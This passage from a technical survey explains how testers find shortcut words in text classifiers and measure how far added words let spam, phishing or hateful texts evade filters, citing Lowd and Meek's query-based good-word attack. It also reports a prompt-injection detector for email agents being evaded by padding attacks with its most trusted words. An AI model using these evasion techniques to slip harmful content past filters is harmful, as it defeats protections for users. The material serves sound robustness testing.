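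Eisenstein objects that links between words and labels arise even in well-collected data. In reviews such as "the pizza was delicious" or "the pizza wasn't disappointing", the verb and the adjective would each be unrelated to the sentiment only if reviewers used negation in exactly half of all positive reviews and exactly half of all negative ones. People do not write like that, and a more complicated grammar would require many more such coincidences. Almost every word in real text therefore has some link to the label. A tester who treated every such link as a fault would have to stop a spam filter from using the words that best identify spam.

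In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) offer a more practical way to sort them, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word with another suitable one would change the text's true label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would change that text's label to the original one. Replacing the film title "Titanic" in a review hardly ever changes the sentiment, and neither does adding it, so both probabilities are close to zero. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. A good classifier should ignore "Titanic" but has to use "not", along with the words around it.

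An attacker can insert irrelevant words like "Titanic" almost anywhere without changing the meaning, so testers should rank these first. Words that are necessary but not sufficient need a different test, because removing one may rightly change the verdict. Similarly, a hate speech detector should treat profanity as evidence but not as proof. Yet *Data Checklist* (2024) found that, in one well-known set of tweets, profanity contained almost all the information that a small language model could use to predict the label.

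### Reading the list

A list of high-ranking words can reveal how the data was collected. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ranked the words in two sets of tweets by PMI. In the set closer to a random sample, the top ten words for abuse were mostly swear words and insults. The other set came from searches for topics likely to attract abuse. Its top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the tweets were sexist remarks about female football commentators.

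A classifier trained on the second set flagged 70% of 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, though at most 5% of them were abusive. In this case the words on the list would be most useful to someone who wanted to get harmless posts removed.

The period a dataset covers can also create accidental links between words and labels. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (2021) used LMI and found that "barack obama" was strongly linked to the label "fake" in headlines from before 2015, as were "bill gates" and "donald trump" in another dataset. The accidental links in a dataset are so distinctive that *idSCD* (2026) uses them to infer whether a model was trained on it.

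Comparing datasets helps separate such local accidents from more general patterns. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, calculated PMI for hate speech on four platforms, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. "RT", which marks a retweet, ranked third on Twitter but dropped out of the combined top ten. Other doubtful words, including "people" and the names of minorities, stayed high in the ranking, so a word that predicts the label across platforms can still be an artefact.

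Two annotators then labelled the top 200 words and word fragments as potentially hateful or not and as related to a minority or not. Their agreement was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the remaining disputes were about meaning and had no obvious answer. Wang and Culotta, in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, instead train a second classifier on a limited number of examples to tell accidental links from genuine ones. This saves labour, but somebody still has to label the examples, and a tester will want to read the top of the list anyway.

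### Combinations, length and overlap

A ranking of single words can miss a strong link between a label and a pair of words. Suppose the words X and Y each appear in 400 messages, half of them allowed, so each has a z of 0 and would not be on the list. They appear together in 100 messages, 90 of them allowed, so the pair has a z of 8 when treated as a single feature.

Ten thousand words form almost 50 million pairs, which raises the corrected threshold from about 4.75 to about 6.25, so a pair needs more evidence than a single word. Testers can reduce the number of pairs by considering only neighbouring words, as Schuster and colleagues did, or only pairs that appear often enough to pass the threshold. They should also check that a pair adds information beyond its two words. Two independent words like A would predict "allowed" with 97% probability when they appear together, so a pair with that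 share adds none. Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search for candidate patterns, then test which ones a model uses.

The same formulas work for any feature that a text either has or lacks. To test length, for example, the tester can treat "longer than 200 words" as if it were a word.

For classifiers that compare two texts, the number of words they share can be a shortcut. Inference models tend to predict "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise, even if it rearranges them into a different claim. Joshi and colleagues tested two models trained on MNLI on such pairs from the HANS dataset, where the words overlap completely but the correct answer is not entailment. BERT got 12.9% right and RoBERTa-large got 56.2%. On high-overlap MNLI pairs with the same correct answer, they scored 82.5% and 93.6%. Many of the HANS pairs also use grammar that is rare in MNLI, such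 as the passive voice, so the low scores do not measure reliance on overlap alone.

### Style and subject matter

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether models also learn subtler patterns. They sorted shortcuts into three classes: occurrence covers the presence of particular words, style covers how someone writes, and concept covers what else the text discusses. They divided these classes into seven types, which they planted in business reviews, short texts labelled with one of four emotions, and reviews that rate how a beer feels in the mouth.

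The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent with the planted patterns at full strength. In each cell, the left figure is for a test set with the same pattern as the training data, and the right figure is for a test set where the pattern is misleading.

| Shortcut | What went with the label | Business reviews | Emotions | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence: single term | "Honestly" | 63.4 → 36.4 | 91.4 → 20.3 | |
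| Occurrence: synonyms | One of 15 phrases like "to be honest" | 63.5 → 44.8 | 91.0 → 50.2 | |
| Occurrence: category | A country rather than a city | 65.0 → 38.1 | 91.5 → 33.7 | |
| Style: register | Formal rather than casual language | 60.8 → 41.5 | 89.1 → 30.2 | |
| Style: author | Shakespeare's style rather than Hemingway's | 60.4 → 33.3 | 73.7 → 18.7 | |
| Concept: occurrence | A remark on aroma rather than appearance | | | 78.8 → 66.4 |
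| Concept: correlation | A matching opinion of the aroma | | | 91.2 → 69.5 |

A word ranking can miss a shortcut that is spread across synonyms. If the 400 messages with word A were instead divided equally among 15 interchangeable phrases, each phrase would appear in about 27 messages and have a z of 14/√15 ≈ 3.6, below the threshold of 4.75. A model that recognised the phrases' common meaning could still learn the full pattern. Counting the phrases together restores the z of 14, so testers should also rank groups of related words.

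The category shortcut is even harder to find with such a ranking. Zhou and colleagues used 150 countries and 60 cities in training and different ones in the tests, and BERT still relied on the shortcut. An attacker could therefore exploit it with a place name that is not in the training data and so would not appear in the ranking.

They used Llama 2, a language model from 2023, to rewrite the texts for the two style shortcuts. They acknowledge that this may have changed the true label of some middling reviews. Accuracy with the helpful pattern was also much lower in the author-style emotion test than in the other emotion tests, perhaps because the rewriting lost some of the emotion.

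Larger models from 2023 and 2024 usually lost less macro F1 than BERT, but size alone did not protect them. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives every label equal weight. On the emotion texts with a category shortcut, Llama 3 8B fell only from 77.8 to 76.7, while BERT fell from 84.5 to 41.8. But with the authors' styles, Llama 3 8B fell from 56.9 to 20.2. On business reviews with "honestly", the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 72.3 to 16.1, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell only from 51.4 to 47.2.

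Style can become a shortcut without anyone planting it. Wiegand and colleagues found that one author had written 99% of the racist tweets in the football-heavy dataset, and two others had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well on these tweets by recognising how three people write. The author is a hidden common cause of the style and the label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests these patterns separately from cues that the label itself produces, as when a crowd worker writes "nobody" because the instructions ask for a false sentence.

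### Predicting the label from "the" and "of"

Even stop words, which are common function words such as "and", "of" and "the", can carry such patterns. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) removed everything except stop words from a set of texts and shuffled what was left. They trained BERT on these shuffled words and compared it with a simple score that adds up how much more often each stop word appears in one class than in the other. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

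| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Simple stop-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| Twitter emotions | 98.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| SST film reviews | 92.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.6 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| BoolQ yes/no questions | 66.9 | 63.1 | 57.5 |

The simple score did about as well as BERT on three of the datasets, so plain word counts carry much of the signal there. But the stop-word list that Liusie and colleagues used includes "no" and "not", which are real evidence of a bad review even in a shuffled text. The figures therefore overstate how much of the signal is accidental.

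In another test, BERT trained on complete IMDB reviews scored 57.7% when given only stop words, compared with 68.7% when it had trained on stop words only. A model with the same design but no earlier training on general text scored 60.0% after training on the complete reviews. Its predictions on unrelated tweets still followed the stop-word pattern of the film reviews, while BERT's did so only mildly.

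## Checking that the classifier uses what the data show

A high-ranking word is only a candidate shortcut, because the ranking describes the data rather than the classifier. A classifier trained on those data may give the word no weight because the rest of the text is better evidence. In that case, an attacker gains nothing by adding the word, and a developer has no reason to remove it from the training data. To find out whether the classifier relies on a pattern, the tester has to change the pattern in the input or look inside the model.

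A classifier may use its whole input even when part of it is often enough to predict the label. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, classifiers that see only the hypothesis do well. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took pairs that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. RoBERTa models trained on full pairs still used the premise, although the clues in the hypothesis pointed to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on half the input. Whether a model does so depends on the task and the data, so testers have to check their own model.

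### Patterns as executable rules

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this check in UNMASK and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. They showed GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without the labels, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. For each pattern, GPT-4o wrote a description and a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One line returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negations, such as "never" or "didn't". Another returns true if the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

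Code gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked three language models to judge whether a pattern was present, the models agreed with an exact check only 79% to 94% of the time. The code can also be wrong, so a second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each rule with its description and results, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Of 625 proposals, 172 distinct working rules remained.

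For each rule and label, the pairs were counted in a two-by-two table according to whether they had the pattern and whether they had the label. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Unlike the z-statistic, it stays accurate when counts are small.

With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 tests. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would accept only p-values below about 0.0001, to keep down the risk of even one false alarm. Ravuru and Srivastava used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

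p(*k*) ≤ 0.05 × *k* / *m*,

and accepts the *k* smallest. The largest p-value to pass was 0.004, about 40 times the Bonferroni limit. This lets more weak candidates through, which is reasonable when a stricter test follows.

A pattern also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label were at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern was present as when it was absent. Each pattern had to pass these tests on 70% of the sample and again on the remaining 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava scored the patterns that passed by strength, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

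Rules can find patterns that a word ranking misses. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Six of UNMASK's ten rules instead matched terms such as the names of religions and ethnic groups, and together they covered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset tracks.

### Editing the pattern out

UNMASK first screens the patterns on real examples in which the pattern and the true label disagree. For example, if negation is associated with contradiction, the tester takes pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and counts how often the model labels them contradictions. A higher rate than in pairs without negation suggests that the model relies on negation. All ten MNLI patterns passed this screen on both models. But pairs with a negation may be harder in other ways, and four of the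 ten patterns later failed the stricter test on RoBERTa.

In that stricter test, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. To take an invented case, if the premise is "The shop opens every day", the hypothesis "The shop never opens" could become "The shop is shut on Sundays", which still contradicts the premise but has no negation. The rule confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without knowing which label to expect. Each accepted edit gives a shift in the model's probability for the label linked to the pattern:

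Δp = P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text).

Ravuru and Srivastava counted the classifier as using a pattern if the probability fell by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The test compares the average shift with the spread of the individual shifts. One full run cost about $10 in language model fees. The table gives the results for MNLI.

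| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Mean shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
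| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
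| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. These results were the same in all three training runs. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's shifts stayed below three points. Both models had the same training data, so no analysis of the data could have revealed this difference.

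The odds ratio was a poor guide to which patterns the models used. The pattern with the highest ratio (10.01) failed on both models, while word overlap, with ratios just above 3, produced the largest shifts. More than two shared words appear in 88.5% of entailment pairs, while the highest-ratio pattern appears in 1% of contradictions, and a model presumably learns more from a more common pattern.

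The test did not confirm the last pattern, but this is limited evidence that the models ignore it. The pattern's precision and frequency imply that it occurred in only about six of the 1,500 held-out pairs, five of them contradictions, and the edits yielded only 27 distinct pairs for the test. The mean shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shifts for two of the confirmed patterns, but a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting such an effect at the 5% level. Ravuru and Srivastava still think that neither model uses the pattern. A cautious tester would record it as undecided and collect more examples. At Ravuru and Srivastava's 1% threshold, an 80% chance of detection would take about 120 pairs.

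On CivilComments, both models used all ten patterns. Removing identity terms lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 percentage points, and removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered it by about 66 points. But several patterns often occur in one comment, and GPT-4o removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes. When GPT-4o removed the patterns one at a time, exclamations no longer passed the test on BERT.

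### When an edit misleads

The method assumes that an edit doesn't change the correct label. A reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept their label (45 of 50 for inference and 49 of 50 for toxicity). The remaining errors could matter. If one edit in ten changes the true label, as in the inference sample, a model that answers every pair correctly with full confidence will show an average shift of −10 points even though it uses no shortcut. Four of the nine confirmed shifts on MNLI are smaller than 10 points.

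In practice the distortion is probably smaller. The five doubtful inference edits softened the meaning rather than reversing it, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Some of the edits that changed BERT's output also barely changed RoBERTa's, which would be odd if those edits had changed the true label. A tester can check further by making similar edits that leave the pattern in place. If those edits change the probability just as much, the pattern is not the cause.

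Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "stupid". They had enough examples to test five patterns in one set and eight in the other, and confirmed none, with average shifts under one point. They expected this because reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the model should detect.

However, an edit that removes "superb" and keeps the review favourable has to leave other praise in the text, so the output of a crude model that only counts words of praise might hardly change. The result therefore doesn't show that the model handles "superb" sensibly, and an attacker could still try the word in a hostile review. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that a removal test can't show how well a model uses a feature that the correct label really depends on. For those features, the tester should keep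 the word, change the words around it so that the label changes, and check whether the model's prediction changes to match. The new words can also cause problems, which is one reason models scored so differently on the two sets of overlapping pairs that Joshi and colleagues compared.

UNMASK also cannot find patterns that can't be written as a short rule, such as an author's style or a change of topic. Its discovery stage needs labelled text that resembles the training data, but its verification stage needs only the model's probabilities. If the model returns only a label, the tester can count how many labels change instead, though this misses shifts in probability that don't cross the decision threshold.

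### Keeping the pattern and changing the rest

An attacker usually wants to add something to a text, so it also helps to know whether a pattern can produce a verdict by itself. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) searched the training texts for common phrases and kept those associated with one of the model's predictions. They then inserted each phrase into texts for which the model gave both labels a probability near one half. If the average probability of the associated label rose above 70%, they recorded the phrase as a rule. A BERT model trained on film reviews, for instance, treated "because he's" as a sign of a negative review.

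This step removed 50 of 67 candidates for one set of film reviews, but only 3 of 130 for a reading-comprehension dataset. To measure what the method misses, Zhang and colleagues planted nonsense phrases in the training data. When they put the phrases in 80% of texts and gave 90% of those texts the same label, the method found all the phrases in three of the four datasets. Natural artefacts are rarely this common, and detection was less reliable at lower rates.

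DISCO needs the training texts and the model's probabilities but not its internals. It is likely to raise false alarms, because neutral contexts are designed so that a small push changes the prediction. The insertions can also produce gibberish such as "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking", and a model's reaction to gibberish is little guide to how it handles normal text. The method misses rare phrases and does not distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. Four developers judged the rules by hand, and their agreement ranged from complete to no better than chance.

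Gardner and colleagues removed the context by testing the model on single words. For each label in SNLI, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, ignoring words that appeared fewer than 20 times. They gave the model each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the two probabilities. The gap between high-z and low-z words ranged from 8 points for neutral to 15 for entailment. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the gap for entailment was only 2.2 points, perhaps because the model had less data from which to learn the artefacts.

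The probe takes two queries per word and needs only the model's probabilities, so it can shorten a long list of words with little computation. It can wrongly flag a word that other evidence in a full sentence would outweigh, and it misses words that matter only in combination.

### Looking inside the model

A tester with white-box access can use attribution methods, which score each word in an input by its contribution to the verdict. Wang and colleagues used attention weights, which determine how much each word counts in BERT's summary of a text. They averaged each word's weights over a whole collection and lowered the scores of rare words because their averages are unreliable.

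A word with a high score may be a shortcut or real evidence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues compared each word's score on two collections, expecting "good" to matter in all reviews but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. They then replaced the remaining words with near-synonyms and kept those whose replacement changed the model's accuracy most. In one review of a kitchen product, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive. Three crowd workers judged whether each word really determined the sentiment. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts after each step.

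| Reviews | Attention only | After comparing collections | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78 | 100 | 100 |

Even after all three steps, about two thirds of the words for film reviews were false alarms. The high scores for kitchen products came largely from brand names and words like "utensils", which are easy to recognise as irrelevant. The crowd workers also judged only the words' meaning and could not tell whether the model used them.

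Comparing datasets can also hide shortcuts. If a word is an artefact in both datasets, for example because their makers gave crowd workers the same instructions, it will look like real evidence. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, add that a word can be useful in every dataset and still mislead a model, as "good" does in "not good". They instead masked an input's words one at a time, starting with the least important, until the model's verdict changed, and treated the words left just before the change as a possible shortcut. They counted this pattern as a shortcut only if it worked on the original data and the model did worse than usual on texts from another source that contained it.

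With a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, this method found the familiar link between "not" and contradiction, as well as less familiar ones, such as between "soon" and neutral. On a second, deliberately difficult inference dataset, the model's F1 score was 55.6 points lower for pairs with "not" in the hypothesis than for the dataset as a whole. The method requires the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input affect the output) and a second labelled dataset. It shares a weakness with UNMASK's screening stage, because the texts that contain a word may be harder for some other reason.

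Attributions can also be wrong. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted known shortcuts in training data and found that some of the most popular attribution settings did poorly at finding even simple ones. Testers are better off using attributions to choose candidate shortcuts and then confirming them by editing the input text.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) went further and traced a shortcut through the parts of a model. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in only 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. Their classifier, built from the 2019 language model GPT-2, correctly labelled 84.1% of positive test reviews with the original names but 54.3% with the name from the negative training reviews. For negative test reviews, the name from the positive training reviews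 reduced accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%.

The misleading name still lowered accuracy by four points when the link was weaker, with each name appearing in 0.1% of the reviews and 80% of its appearances under the expected label. Each name then appeared in about 25 reviews, which gives a z-statistic of only 3. This is below the corrected threshold of 4.75 for a list of 10,000 words, so a model can also use a pattern that would be excluded from the ranking as noise.

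To find the mechanism, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a random name. They then copied internal signals from the second run into the first, one component at a time, and measured how much the output changed. Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads in the last layers, which carry information between word positions. An early layer added information about the name, and these heads turned it into a signal favouring one label. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so this signal, computed at the name, was fixed before the model had processed the rest of the review.

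With those heads switched off, the misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the shortcut, because the intervention leaves the text unchanged and so avoids the problems of editing it. However, the traced parts of the model accounted for only 57% to 69% of the shortcut's effect, so a tester who watched only those parts would miss the rest. In other models, later heads can compensate for those that a tester switches off, which would make a real shortcut look harmless. The method needs complete access to the model, and Eshuijs and colleagues tested it only on names they had planted.

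## Measuring evasion by added words

A word can influence a classifier and still be of little use to an attacker. If adding the word shifts the probability by only a few points, the verdict changes only for texts that were already near the decision threshold. To measure how many texts a confirmed pattern lets through, the tester adds the pattern to texts that the classifier labels correctly and counts the verdicts that change.

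### Setting up the test

The tester runs the classifier on harmful texts from the test set, adds the candidate words to those it catches, and runs it again. The attack success rate is

ASR = (texts caught before the change but missed after it) / (texts caught before the change).

Suppose a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 spam messages. If 360 of the 900 get through once ten candidate words are added to each, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%. But the added length could itself change some verdicts. The tester therefore adds ten random words to each of the original 900 messages, choosing words that are about as common as the candidates but appear equally often under both labels. If 90 messages get through, adding words of any kind accounts for 10 of the 40 percentage points, and the choice of words accounts for the other 30. The tester should repeat this with several random sets, because one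 set may happen to contain a word with a strong effect.

The control words should go in the same positions as the candidate words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), a study of language models, compared punctuation at chosen positions with random words at random positions, and acknowledges that position explains part of the difference. Scaling the number of added words to the length of the text also helps. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), which tested models that turn text into vectors, set the number of added tokens at 10% of each text's length so that short texts did not change proportionally more than long ones.

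The tester also has to set the classifier's threshold on unaltered legitimate texts, for instance so that it blocks 1% of them, and keep the same threshold for the altered texts. Otherwise a classifier can look robust just because it blocks many legitimate texts too.

Adding random words usually does little to help a message evade a classifier. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls adding random words to a short spam message and getting only 0.04% of the versions past a filter. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector of malicious instructions in email. Padding the attacks with random harmless email did not reduce the share that the detector caught, and padding them with the harmless emails it rated safest had a modest effect. But repeating the words with the most negative weights,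 in padding as long as the attack, caused it to miss many attacks. A test with random padding alone would have missed this weakness to particular words.

*Evasion Attacks* also used unselected text, adding typos, extra spaces and a short polite phrase to a few SMS spam messages. DistilBERT still caught every message it had caught before, and the typos made it catch one it had missed. In a comparison of overall accuracy, such gains would offset some of the attacker's successes, so the ASR counts only texts that the classifier caught before the change.

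### Finding good words through queries

In Lowd and Meek's active experiment, the attacker could send test messages to the filter and see which it blocked, and so no longer had to guess which words had negative weights.

Most messages are so far from the threshold that adding one word doesn't change the verdict. Lowd and Meek therefore turned a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the verdict changed. This gave them two versions that differed by a single word, one on each side of the threshold. The spam version was so close to the threshold that one more word could change its verdict. If adding a dictionary word got it through, that word had a negative weight.

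This finds good words but does not rank them. Lowd and Meek therefore added each good word to the borderline message together with a spam-like word. If the message still got through, the good word had outweighed the spam-like one. They could repeat this with different spam-like words to narrow the list to the strongest good words. The table shows how many words the median blocked spam message then needed to get through, and how many queries it took to find them.

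| How the attacker found the words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the best public source | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Taking the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Searching for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

About 30 words were enough to get half of all blocked spam past either filter. Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 queries are reasonable for delivering 10 million messages, but even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts.

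Querying the filter reduced the number of added words needed for evasion by a factor of about 4 for naive Bayes and 17 for maximum entropy. The average negative weight was almost the same in both filters (−0.024 and −0.023), so the difference comes from the few words that maximum entropy training gives very large negative weights. Queries find these words, but guessing mostly misses them. As a result, the maximum entropy filter, which was more accurate, was harder to evade than naive Bayes when the attacker guessed but easier when the attacker could query it.

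Lowd and Meek tried to make the maximum entropy filter harder to evade by retraining it with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

The attack depends on feedback, and Graham-Cumming argues that defenders can block it. In another experiment, Graham-Cumming sent one user 10,000 messages containing remote images, which loaded when the user opened a message and so showed that it had arrived. This produced a small set of words that got spam through, but blocking remote images would have stopped the attack. That defence works for a personal filter, but on a large mail service a spammer can open an account and check which messages arrive.

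### What retraining fixed

Lowd and Meek also tested whether a filter could learn to ignore the good words. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and altered the spam in one half, adding random words from a list of 1,000 good ones until each message got through. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message as it was. They then added these messages to the training data, with extra copies to give them more weight, and tested the retrained filters on the other half.

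Before retraining, the attack with the best words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, naive Bayes blocked slightly more spam than it had before the attack, and maximum entropy blocked only 0.15% less.

The filters recovered impressively after retraining, but Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary. They chose the number of extra copies that worked best on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should. They also did not report searching again for good words that would get past the retrained filters. The experiment shows that retraining can neutralise words that spammers already use, but not how quickly a spammer could find others. Lowd and Meek only "assume (and hope!)" that the defender is faster.

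Retraining on padded spam can also make a classifier treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming describes an experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. In two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. A tester should therefore measure false alarms again after each retraining.

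### Padding against recent email filters

Good-word attacks still work on some newer filters. In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) padded malicious emails with text from legitimate ones and left the headers and links unchanged. At the highest setting, the padding made up 80% of the message body.

They report F1, which understates the damage because a detector that flags every email in a balanced collection still scores 0.67. Since the legitimate emails did not change, one can calculate from F1 the recall, which is the share of malicious emails that a detector catches. The table gives the resulting recall for the three detectors they tested without retraining.

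| Detector | Legitimate emails blocked | Malicious emails caught, no padding | Malicious emails caught, 80% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes | 0.3% | 92% | 1% |
| A public DistilBERT phishing detector | 6.5% | 94% | 61% |
| A public BERT phishing detector | 3.5% | 78% | 54% |

SpamBayes, which adds up evidence from individual words, caught almost none of the padded emails. The two language models caught more, but they also blocked at least ten times as much legitimate mail. At SpamBayes's false-alarm rate they would have caught fewer padded emails, so the comparison exaggerates their advantage.

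Shang and colleagues' own detector looks mainly at relations between parts of an email, such as whether the sender's domain matches the links. Its F1 fell only from 0.968 to 0.958. A small drop is plausible because padding the body does not change the sender or the links, but they refitted this detector on the padded emails, so the figure is not a clean measure of evasion after training. They also had no control with neutral text of the same length, so the results do not show how much of the drop in performance came from legitimate-sounding words.

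A threshold set on one collection can also work poorly on another. *CyberCane* (2026) describes a phishing detector that scores emails by their resemblance to known attacks. Padding each phishing email with an equal length of legitimate text cut the detector's recall to between 25% and 85%, depending on the setting. The 85% comes from a setting in which the detector also blocked 26.9% of legitimate mail, far more than the 1% its threshold was meant to block. Scoring segments of each message separately made padding much less effective.

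Measuring the ASR at a single threshold can mislead even when the false-positive rate is correct. Suppose the added words lower every message's spam score by 1. Messages that originally scored between 3 and 4 then get past a threshold of 3, while those that scored between 5 and 6 get past a threshold of 5. The ASR depends on how many blocked messages lie just above the threshold, and that number can differ greatly from one threshold to another. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried blocking 5% of legitimate mail instead of 10%, their filters became more vulnerable. Testers should therefore report the ASR at several false-positive rates, including the one at which the classifier will operate.

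### When length explains the result

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained BERT and GPT-2 to detect spam in two email collections. They then added words to the spam, either as a list or worked into sentences. They chose the words by attacking a simpler classifier and keeping the influential words that appeared only in legitimate mail. The table gives the range of results across both models, both collections and both ways of adding the words.

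| Where the words went | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0–11% |
| Start of the message | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 27–53% |
| End of the message | 1–12% |

Tang and Li attribute this pattern to the way early context influences how a language model processes the rest, but there may be a simpler explanation. They cut every input to 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their lists had 11 and 23 words, many of them unusual names that a model splits into several tokens. Words added at the start of a message could therefore fill most or all of the input, leaving the model little or no spam to classify, while words added at the end of a long message would have been cut off. Adding an equally long list of random words at the start would have distinguished the two explanations, but Tang and Li did not test this.

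Added length was also a problem in an influential study of hate speech. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven detectors and appended between 10 and 50 random words to each hateful text. In one version, the words came from the 1,000 most common words in English books, excluding function words such as "the". In the other, they were common words from the harmless texts in the detector's training data. The table shows F1 for the hateful class.

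| Detector | Training texts | No added words | Common English words | Words from harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Simple neural network on characters | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU network on words | Hateful, offensive and ordinary tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU network on words | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
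| CNN+GRU network on words | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM network on words | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression on words | Hateful, offensive and ordinary tweets, as three classes | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

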